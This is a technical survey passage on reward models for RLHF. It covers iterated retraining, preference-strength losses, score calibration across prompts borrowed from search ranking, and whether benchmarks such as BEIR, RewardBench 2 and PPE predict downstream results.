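The policy changes during training, so developers may need to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model several times. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this. A policy with 410 million parameters generated the responses, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labelers. After each round, they trained a new, much smaller reward model on only the latest comparisons, a sample from all rounds, or all comparisons so far.

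All three approaches beat a single round, and keeping all the comparisons worked best. But by the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as much data as the others. With equal amounts of data, a mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the latest ones alone, so the benefit of keeping old comparisons seems to come mostly from having more data. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds.

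### Adapting without new labels

New human labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old ones instead. A pair counts for more if the current policy is likelier to write its two responses than the original policy was:

weight = ( π(chosen) · π(rejected) ) / ( π₁(chosen) · π₁(rejected) )

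where π is the current policy and π₁ the original one. If the chosen response has become three times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the pair's weight is 1.5.

On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, retraining the reward model this way raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. However, most of the gain may come from a change to the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference, rather than from the weights. The researchers moved that reference forward with each round. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

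The weights were also nearly uniform, because raw weights can differ enormously between pairs and Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to shrink those differences. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable would still keep about 90% of its weight.

The reward model can also label the policy's new responses itself. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. Training then raises the scores of responses above this average and lowers the scores of those below it. To avoid learning from near ties, the method skips responses close to the average at first, then gradually includes them. With a starting margin of 0.5, for example, a response must at first be at least 1.1 points from the average to be included.

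This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. The method can make a reward model more consistent, but it adds no outside information that could correct a confident mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise found only limited gains from a reward model's own labels, and larger gains when the reward model also received information from inside the policy.

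### How much better is the better response?

A label that records only which response won is the same whether people preferred that response slightly or strongly. Recording the strength of the preference also helps predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to recover this information from signals such as how quickly a person chose or how many people agreed. Such signals can mislead when they come from different people. A slow reader may spend longer on an easy choice than a fast reader spends on a hard one. ResponseRank therefore works in three steps:

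1. Group comparisons in which the signal should mean the same thing, such as those by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Train the reward model to reproduce this ranking with a Plackett-Luce loss.

The loss ranks whole comparisons instead of single responses. Each comparison's score is the gap s between the winner's reward and the loser's, and an extra item with a fixed score of 0 always comes last. For a strong preference with gap s₁ and a weak one with gap s₂, the probability of the correct ranking is

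exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1 ) × exp(s₂) / ( exp(s₂) + 1 )

The extra item adds the 1 in each denominator and pushes the winner's reward above the loser's. When the group has only one comparison, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the reward model gives both comparisons a reward gap of 1. The Bradley-Terry loss would widen both gaps equally, with a gradient of 0.27 each. ResponseRank widens the strong preference's gap with a gradient of 0.58 and narrows the weak one's with a gradient of 0.15. A doubtful label on a near miss therefore does less damage, provided the signal identifies the preference as weak.

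### Which signals of strength work?

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They averaged the results over 30 runs:

- **Agreement among annotators** raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- **Stated strength**, which annotators gave as "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.
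- **Response time** didn't help. Annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, so the times may say little about how hard each choice was.

Agreement is useful for near misses because a split vote shows that two responses are close, even if it doesn't show which is better. But measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair, and large preference datasets typically have only one. The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, so it may not lower labeling costs for a developer who would otherwise pay for one judgment per pair.

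The ranking loss beat the main Bradley-Terry model on held-out MultiPref pairs even when the preference strengths were random, apparently because it reduced overfitting. That advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2, where only informative signals helped.

The same experiments suggest that easy negatives still have some value. A third pass through the data made the Bradley-Terry model worse on MultiPref but better on RewardBench 2, with most of the gain in a category that tests whether responses stick to the prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the model was still learning to detect off-topic responses while overfitting in other ways. Adding a few unrelated responses to the training data might teach the model to detect them sooner, and their labels would almost never be wrong.

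### Comparison with teacher margins in search

Search researchers can get the same kind of information from a teacher model's scores, as with the MarginMSE loss. If the teacher's score gaps for two pairs are 4 and 0.5, the reranker learns those numbers, whereas ResponseRank would learn only that the first gap is larger.

Using only the order of the gaps makes sense for human signals, which have no common scale. Unlike a ranking of passages, a ranking of gaps contains information about how far apart the scores are, and enough comparisons can determine the scores up to a linear rescaling.

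A teacher's margins are cheaper and more consistent than human signals, but they pass on the teacher's biases. This is a bigger risk for preferences than for relevance, because a teacher biased toward long responses would score a long, nearly correct response well above a better one. If four people disagreed about the same pair, their disagreement would at least show that the label was doubtful.

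## Can scores be compared across prompts?

A standard reward model can rank responses to the same prompt, but its scores don't reliably show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. The usual losses compare only candidates for the same prompt, so they leave the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined. This doesn't affect best-of-N or the goal of policy training, but it can ruin a fixed cutoff for acceptable responses. Search researchers set the level by adding a second loss with absolute labels, and reward models can learn it the same way if such labels are available.

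### Why training ignores a constant

Suppose a model adds a constant c to every score for one prompt. The pairwise and softmax losses stay the same:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

exp(s₁ + c) / Σ exp(sᵢ + c) = exp(c) · exp(s₁) / ( exp(c) · Σ exp(sᵢ) ) = exp(s₁) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

The constant can differ for every prompt, because no term in the loss contains scores from two prompts. The table shows two reward models that have the same training loss.

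| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, good | 3 | 5 |
| Prompt A, poor | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt B, good | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt B, poor | 1 | −1 |

Both models score the good response to each prompt two points above the poor one, so both have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.127 and perfect pairwise accuracy. Suppose a developer accepts every response that scores above 2. Using Model 1, they would accept only the two good responses. Using Model 2, they would accept both responses to prompt A and neither response to prompt B. No other cutoff would separate Model 2's good responses from its poor ones, because it scores the poor response to A higher than the good response to B.

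Training on full rankings doesn't help, because the Plackett-Luce probability is a product of softmax terms and the constant cancels in each one.

Binary cross-entropy determines the absolute level of each score, because it trains the logistic function of the score to match the probability that the document is relevant. However, it generalized worst in the search comparisons.

With the softmax loss, the overall level of the scores can drift very far. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on three public search datasets. On one of them, Istella, the softmax loss produced a better ranking than binary cross-entropy (nDCG@10 of 0.684 against 0.656). They then converted the scores to probabilities and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities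 and observed frequencies. It was 0.956 for the softmax network and 0.028 for the cross-entropy network. Only 3.7% of Istella's documents count as relevant, so the softmax network must have given nearly every document a probability close to 1.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A reward model's win probabilities are calibrated if responses it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. Its absolute scores are calibrated if a given score means the same quality on every prompt. Search researchers call the second property scale calibration when the scores match an outside scale, such as relevance grades from 0 to 3 or users' click rate.

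A model can predict win probabilities accurately without having scores that are comparable across prompts, and vice versa. If people prefer the good response to the poor one 88% of the time, Model 2's win probabilities are exactly right, although its scores are useless for comparing prompts. If all of Model 1's scores were multiplied by ten, a cutoff of 20 would still separate good responses from poor ones, but the model would now predict that the good response wins almost every time.

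The Bradley-Terry loss encourages calibration only in win probabilities. It is a "proper scoring rule", meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Roitman (2026) points out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that such a rule supplies the right incentive but doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. Noisy labels, too small a network or a change in the kind of data can all leave the model miscalibrated.

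### When the level matters

The level matters when a system compares a score with a fixed number. For example, a chatbot might decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, if its best response scores below a cutoff. The level also matters when a developer wants to find the prompts on which a policy does worst. Comparing two policies by their average scores is safe if both answered the same prompts, since the constants cancel, but not if they answered different ones.

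Combining several rewards is more complicated. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 2 for both. Adding the scores favors A, and would still favor A if the safety model scored both responses 3 points higher. But a cautious developer might rank each response by the lower of its two scores. That rule favors B, but it would favor A if both safety scores were 3 points higher.

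The result of adding safety and helpfulness scores depends on their units. In a Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead multiplies the odds that people prefer a response by about 2.7, so a model trained on inconsistent labels learns small gaps between responses. If people agree more about safety than about helpfulness, the safety scores will have larger gaps and get more weight in the sum than the developer intended.

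In best-of-N, the constant is the same for all N responses, so it can't change which one wins. It also can't change the best policy under the usual KL penalty. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for that policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Adding c to every reward for the prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), which cancels. If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and score 1 and 0, the best policy with β at 0.5 gives the first a probability of 88%. The answer is the same if they score 6 and 5.

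A constant can still make training noisier, because the algorithm works from a few sampled responses rather than the exact average. Subtracting the group's mean score, as Tamber and colleagues did, removes the constant.

The scale of a prompt's rewards does change the best policy. If the two responses score 2 and 0, the first gets 98%. Matrenok and colleagues use this to make training concentrate on hard problems. They prove that training a policy to solve a problem at least once in k attempts has the same optimum as ordinary training with that problem's reward multiplied by

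k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

where p is the final policy's success rate on the problem. With four attempts, the multiplier is 0.004 for a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time and 2.9 for one that it solves 10% of the time. So if a reward model happens to use a wider range of scores on some prompts than on others, it changes how hard training pushes on each of them.

### Adding a regression loss

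The simplest fix in search is to rescale the scores after training. Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with the formula σ(a·s + b), where σ is the logistic function. It uses the same a and b for every query, so it can correct a shift that all queries share but not one that varies from query to query.

Another remedy is to train with two losses at once, binary cross-entropy to set the level and softmax to improve the ranking. Bai and colleagues show that these two losses want different scores. If P is the probability that a document is relevant, they pull its score toward these targets:

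- **Binary cross-entropy:** log P − log(1 − P)
- **Softmax:** log P + a constant shared by the whole list

For two documents with relevance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, binary cross-entropy is minimized by a score gap of 1.79 and softmax loss by a gap of 0.69, so no pair of scores can minimize both. The conflict nearly disappears when relevance is rare. With probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the two gaps are 0.70 and 0.69.

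Their solution is to replace the exponential in the softmax with the logistic function. For a list with labels yᵢ of 1 (relevant) or 0, the combined loss is

(1 − α) · Σ BCE(sᵢ, yᵢ) − α · (1/C) · Σ yᵢ · log( σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ) )

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, C is the number of relevant documents and α sets the balance between the two parts. In the example, binary cross-entropy wants σ(s) to be 0.8 and 0.4. The first document's share is then 0.8 / 1.2 = 67%, which is also what the second part wants, so one set of scores minimizes both. The second part can't set the level alone, since probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 would give the same shares.

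The table compares these methods on three datasets. Log loss is the average binary cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| Training | Web30K nDCG@10 | Web30K log loss | Yahoo nDCG@10 | Yahoo log loss | Istella nDCG@10 | Istella log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.685 | 0.430 | 0.656 | 0.061 |
| Softmax | 0.458 | 23.772 | 0.699 | 15.996 | 0.684 | 60.591 |
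| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.458 | 0.610 | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.684 | 0.063 |
| Binary cross-entropy and softmax | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.701 | 0.463 | 0.686 | 0.064 |
| Binary cross-entropy and compatible loss | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.063 |

Platt scaling removed most of the softmax network's error, so most of the shift was the same for all queries. On Yahoo's data, a larger error remained, and shifts that vary between queries may account for some of it.

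The compatible loss ranked best on all three datasets, but its lead over the ordinary combination was at most 0.004. The comparison slightly favors the combined losses over binary cross-entropy at ranking, because the researchers selected the binary cross-entropy networks by log loss and the others by nDCG@10. Still, setting the level of the scores didn't make the rankings worse.

The difference mattered more at YouTube, where other parts of the search system rely on predicted click rates. Compared with a model trained on binary cross-entropy alone, the ordinary combination raised nDCG@10 by 0.15% but lowered a measure of click prediction by 0.37%. The compatible loss raised nDCG@10 by 0.13% and the click prediction measure by 0.22%. In a live test on millions of users, the compatible loss increased the rate of clicks on search results by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

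### Would the same loss suit a reward model?

A developer would need an absolute label for each response, such as whether it is acceptable. The conflict between binary cross-entropy and softmax would then be more serious than in search, because most responses are acceptable. If two responses have a 95% and a 90% chance of being acceptable, binary cross-entropy is minimized when their scores differ by 0.75, and softmax when they differ by 0.05.

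The Bradley-Terry loss may avoid this conflict. Suppose that people always prefer an acceptable response to an unacceptable one, and that the training data include only pairs with one of each. If two responses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 of being acceptable, the first is the only acceptable one 48% of the time, and the second 8% of the time. The first therefore wins 48 / 56 = 86% of these pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.79, the same gap that minimizes binary cross-entropy. Real preferences also distinguish between two acceptable responses, so the match wouldn't be perfect.

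The HelpSteer2 data would suit a test of such a combination. Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings and then on the preferences, so nothing in the second stage kept the scores at the level set in the first.

### Scoring an explanation instead of the document

*Explain then Rank* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such losses are hard to use with rerankers that read text. Bai and colleagues trained small networks on numerical features, with about 19,000 or more training queries per dataset. Text collections with graded labels often have fewer than 100 queries, and long lists may not fit in memory with a large reranker.

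Their alternative is to have a language model write an explanation of how relevant the document is, then train a BERT reranker to predict the grade from that explanation alone. In one version, the language model decides whether the document is relevant and explains why. In the other, it writes arguments for and against the document's relevance.

A single explanation could sound certain and still be wrong, so for the first version the researchers sample several and merge them. They add a sentence to the merged text only if it differs enough from those already included. When the language model is uncertain, its explanations reach different conclusions, and the merged text contains arguments for both sides. The reranker can then give the document an intermediate score. Averaging several runs had a similar effect on the scores from Jedidi and colleagues' reasoning reranker.

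The method reduced calibration error by up to 25% while matching or improving the rankings. The researchers had to change how they measured this error because 58% of the passages in their TREC data have a grade of 0 and only 6% have a grade of 3. By the usual measure, a model that gave every passage the average grade of 0.68 would have no calibration error. The researchers instead computed the error separately for each grade and averaged the results, which gives that model an error of 1.16 grades. Developers who test reward models on mostly good responses could have the same problem with the usual measure.

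### Turning comparisons into targets

*zELO* (Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues, 2025) trains rerankers on absolute targets without human grades. Language models compare pairs of documents, and a statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry converts the results into an Elo-style score for each document. A reranker then learns to predict those scores from one document at a time.

Regression on such targets prevents the model from adding an arbitrary constant to its scores, but whether the targets are comparable across queries depends on the comparisons used to produce them. If every comparison is between documents for the same query, the ratings for different queries have no common level. Setting each query's average rating to zero would give the best of 100 irrelevant documents a high target. A common scale requires links between queries, such as comparisons between documents for different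 queries or a few documents with known grades.

### Learning the level from users' reactions

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took absolute labels for a reward model from real conversations with chatbots. A language model read the user's message following a response and classified the user's reaction to that response. After dropping unclear cases, the researchers had 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

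Their reward model estimates the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so adding a constant to one prompt's scores would raise the loss.

To test whether the scores were comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues collected 948 responses that users had received well or badly. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response scores higher than a randomly chosen badly received one, which usually answers a different prompt. WildReward did significantly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs.

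The test favors WildReward, though, because its labels came from the same source and nearly the same process as the training data. A model could also do well just by recognizing prompts that tend to lead to complaints. Scoring the prompts without the responses would show how much of the advantage comes from the prompts alone. Since the other models had different training data, the result also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs from the same conversations would be a fairer comparison.

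The study's other results concern comparisons within a prompt. WildReward's win probabilities had a calibration error of 2.8% after Platt scaling, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. When the researchers kept only the half of pairs with the largest score gaps, accuracy rose to 87%. A system that abstains on close pairs can use these gaps without knowing the absolute quality of either response. Training with WildReward also produced a better policy than training with ArmoRM, but it used the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would have made no difference.

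Users' reactions can also set scores at the wrong level. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the first version of the labels counted those refusals as bad responses. Correcting 572 labels raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on requests that it should refuse from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher than a refusal, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction seems to have raised the scores of refusals in general, including unjustified ones.

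### Good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps preference pairs but adds a rough absolute label. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to those digits. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

Σ P(chosen gets rating s) · P(rejected gets a rating below s)

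where the sum runs over the nine ratings. The score is the average rating.

Limiting ratings to a fixed range doesn't tie them to an absolute level of quality. If the model assigns each rating with certainty, the loss is the same whether it rates the chosen response 9 and the rejected one 8, or rates them 2 and 1. Training also pushes the ratings of chosen responses toward 9, even when they are only the better of two bad responses.

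The researchers therefore labeled each response good, normal or bad, and trained the model to rate good responses 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. With strict ranges, training would not reward a wider gap between a good response and a bad one once both ratings were in the right range, so the final method loosens the ranges.

Training the original 32-billion-parameter language model on preferences alone reduced its calibration error for the three quality levels on RewardBench from 26.7% to 10.6%. Adding the quality labels reduced it to 5.2%. Average accuracy on four reward model benchmarks was almost the same with the labels (73.9%) as without them (74.2%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no benefit from the labels. The researchers consider RewardBench contaminated and report a second accuracy average that excludes it, so the calibration figures need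 confirmation on newer data.

Not all the data needs quality labels. In a test on role-playing conversations, adding an equal number of general preference pairs without them raised the average score from 65.4% to 70.2%.

### Correcting scores by source

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct a shift that depends instead on which language model wrote the response. They found that reward models overrate some language models, especially Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, compared with how often people prefer them on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots.

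The correction adds the same number to all of the overrated model's scores, so that its average win probability against another model matches the rate implied by their Arena ratings. Suppose the ratings imply that it wins 36% of the time, but the reward model scores it one point higher than the other model on every prompt, which implies 73%. Adding −1.6 to its scores lowers this to 36%. Zhu and colleagues then used the corrected scores to label 20,000 pairs and trained the reward model further on them.

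Training on corrected labels raised a Skywork reward model's average accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5%, while training on uncorrected labels gave 70.0%. Its accuracy on chat rose by 5.2 points. The average gain across five reward models was 0.7 points, and the model with the least initial bias got slightly worse.

A single correction is crude because it lowers the scores of the overrated model's good and bad responses equally. Chosen responses in the training pairs contained emojis 2.4 times as often as rejected ones before the correction and 0.6 times as often afterward, so the method may have replaced a bias toward emojis with a bias against them. Separate corrections for six types of prompt worked better, raising the RM-Bench average from 71.4% to 72.3%.

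CHARM can't make scores comparable across prompts. Both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, so any constant added to all of that prompt's scores cancels before CHARM calculates its correction.

### Replacing a score with its rank

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) discards the original scale. For each prompt, it generates 100 responses from the reference policy and scores them. A new response's reward is the share of those 100 that it beats, with ties counting as half. A response that beats 90 of them gets 0.90, whether its raw score was 3 or 300.

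The new reward depends only on the order of the raw scores, so it removes differences between prompts in level and scale. On ten random prompts, the relation between raw scores and ranks varied from prompt to prompt. With 100 samples, there is a 95% chance that the estimated ranks for a prompt are all within 0.14 of their true values.

At the same distance from the reference policy, policies trained on these ranks had better win rates than those from several other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about equal win rates on summarization. A further transformation that favors the top ranks improved win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization when both policies used best-of-four. A larger reward model judged all of these comparisons. Since adding a constant to the scores can't affect the best policy, in theory the benefit of using ranks comes from changing the spacing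 between scores.

Ranks are comparable across prompts only in a limited sense. A rank of 0.95 means a response is unusually good for the reference policy on that prompt. If all 100 reference answers to a math problem are wrong, a slightly more plausible wrong answer can get a rank near 1. A developer could use ranks to give every prompt a similar influence on training, but would need absolute labels to decide which responses are good enough to show a user.

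## Does accuracy in the training domain predict accuracy elsewhere?

Accuracy in the training domain only partly predicts accuracy elsewhere. Search systems that did best on their training domain also tended to do best on new ones, but many of them still scored lower on the new domains than BM25, a word-matching formula. A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results well but policy training results poorly.

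### When BM25 beat newer systems

Early neural search systems looked far better than BM25 partly because researchers usually trained and tested them on the same dataset. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) compared ten systems on 18 datasets other than MS MARCO, with tasks such as checking facts, predicting citations and finding duplicate questions. For BM25 and the seven systems whose only search training was on MS MARCO, the table shows nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and the average change from BM25's score on the 18 other datasets.

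| System | Design | MS MARCO | Other datasets, compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 0.228 | |
| DeepCT | BM25 with learned word weights | 0.296 | −27.9% |
| docT5query | BM25 with generated queries added to documents | 0.338 | +1.6% |
| SPARTA | learned word matching | 0.351 | −20.3% |
| ANCE | bi-encoder | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| ColBERT | late interaction | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| TAS-B | bi-encoder | 0.408 | −2.8% |
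| MiniLM reranker | cross-encoder | 0.413 | +11% |

All seven models beat BM25 on MS MARCO, by 7 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, but four of them did worse than BM25 on average across the 18 other datasets. DeepCT did worse than BM25 on all 18, and TAS-B did worse on ten.

Across the seven neural systems, the rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.71, so MS MARCO accuracy was a fair guide to which system would generalize best, but no guide to whether it would beat BM25. Thakur and colleagues conclude that accuracy in the training domain is a poor guide to generalization, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

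The reranker generalized best, beating BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets. It lost on ArguAna and Touché-2020, which both involve finding arguments.

Some of the reranker's lead over the bi-encoders came from missing labels. Annotators can't judge every document, so they judge what existing systems retrieve, and the benchmark counts everything else as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus, annotators had not judged 14.4% of the top ten results from ANCE, a bi-encoder, compared with 1.6% of those from the reranker, which chose from documents BM25 had retrieved. After Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents, ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735 and the reranker's from 0.757 to 0.760, which closed about three quarters of the gap.

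Neural retrievers have improved since then. *Hypencoder Revisited* (Eichholtz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for newer systems on 13 of the BEIR datasets. repLLaMA, a bi-encoder with 7 billion parameters, beats BM25 on 12 of them. The exception is Touché-2020, where BM25 still beats every neural retriever listed in the paper.

### Thirteen datasets instead of five

Eichholtz and colleagues checked claims about the Hypencoder, a retriever that replaces the bi-encoder's dot product. It turns each query into a small neural network, which takes a document's vector and returns a score. They reproduced the original study's generalization results on five BEIR datasets, then added eight more datasets. The table gives average nDCG@10 for the Hypencoder, for BE-Base (an ordinary bi-encoder trained under the same conditions) and for TAS-B.

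| Datasets | Hypencoder | BE-Base | TAS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.329 |
| Eight added | 0.493 | 0.482 | 0.504 |

The Hypencoder beat TAS-B on all five original datasets but on only three of the eight new ones. More than half of its original lead over TAS-B came from TREC-COVID, where annotators had not seen 32% of TAS-B's top results.

BE-Base is the fairer comparison, and there the lead shrank less, from 0.017 to 0.011. But all of the remaining lead comes from one dataset, Natural Questions, and the two systems are practically tied on the other seven.

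With only five datasets, one or two unusual ones can determine the average, as happened with ArguAna in earlier comparisons of losses and late interaction. Nothing suggests that the original researchers chose the datasets to favor their system.

### How large is the drop?

Raw scores can't show how much accuracy a ranker loses outside its training domain, because some datasets are harder than others. A better measure is how much a reranker improves on the order it receives.

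*Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (Gupta, You and colleagues, 2025) compares BlockRank with other rerankers on the same candidates, retrieved by the bi-encoder Contriever. BlockRank is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reads 100 documents in one pass. To save computation, each document's tokens attend only to that document and the instructions, while the query's tokens attend to everything. The table shows each reranker's gain over Contriever's own order, in nDCG@10 points on a 100-point scale.

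| Reranker | Source of training labels | Gain on MS MARCO | Average gain on ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | MS MARCO | +6.3 | +4.7 |
| RankVicuna | GPT-3.5 | −4.0 | +5.7 |
| RankZephyr | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | +2.0 | +8.5 |
| BlockRank | MS MARCO | +7.9 | +9.1 |

The cross-encoder's gain was about a quarter smaller on unfamiliar data, while BlockRank's was slightly larger. Contriever was also trained on MS MARCO, so its rankings may have left less room for improvement on MS MARCO. The ten other datasets don't include ArguAna and Touché-2020, where the BEIR reranker scored below BM25.

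RankVicuna shows most clearly why choosing a model by its score on one dataset is risky. It scored 10 points lower than the cross-encoder on MS MARCO but one point higher elsewhere. Training on MS MARCO's incomplete labels can give a model an advantage on that dataset that doesn't carry over to others.

### Two benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on pairs of responses in chat, reasoning and safety. Leading models now get more than 95% of the pairs right. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

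| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then by hand |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answers | Majority vote, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing when they shouldn't | Rubrics, then by hand |
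| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different prompt | By checking the method, not each case |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers, alongside several right ones | By hand |

Outside the Ties domain, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, and the format alone could explain much of that drop. If a model scores the good response above a bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the good response above all three bad responses 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

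Ties includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right answers. If "red" scores 3, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1, the model passes. If "green" scores only 1.5, the model fails the second test, because the gap between red and green (1.5) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.5).

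*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as math and coding problems, each with 32 responses from the same language model. The wrong responses are the language model's own mistakes, like those a reward model would score in best-of-N.

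### Do the benchmarks predict useful results?

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so the high correlation doesn't show that the benchmark can separate the best few.

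The results of policy training were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy, which had started from a different version of Llama. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the best reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

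Frick and colleagues tested whether PPE's scores for reward models matched people's opinions of policies trained with those models. Nine reward models each labeled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies. PPE's scores correlated with the policies' ratings at 0.77, while the original RewardBench's scores correlated negatively.

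With only nine reward models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and types of prompt, which makes it easier to find a high correlation by chance. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the Llama model they started from, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

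### What could play the part of BM25?

BM25 is a useful baseline because it needs no training and relies on one obvious signal. The closest equivalent for reward models is response length. PPE includes a baseline that picks the longer response, which matched people's votes 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the 13 trained reward models did.

| Model | Agreement with votes | Agreement when the shorter response won | Picking the correct answer |
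|---|---|---|---|
| Length baseline | 59.8% | 6.1% | 46% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted as a judge | 64.3% | 45.3% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge | 66.5% | 50.1% | 63% |

A reward model can be useful even if it loses to the length baseline. Nemotron agreed with the votes slightly less often than the baseline did, but it was far better at finding correct answers and at recognizing when a short response was better. Starling-RM-34B beat the baseline by 3 points overall but was right only 39% of the time when people chose the shorter response, so much of its apparent skill may come from favoring longer responses. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the shorter response.

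Length is also a much weaker baseline than BM25, which ranks documents reasonably well in most domains. On coding problems, the longer response was the correct one only 31% of the time. A general language model prompted to judge responses is a more demanding comparison, since it hasn't been trained on the developer's preference data. With the best prompt Frick and colleagues tried, GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes, more than any of the trained reward models did. If a new reward model can't beat such a judge on unfamiliar data, its preference training may have done little except lower the cost of judging.

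### The same responses in different words

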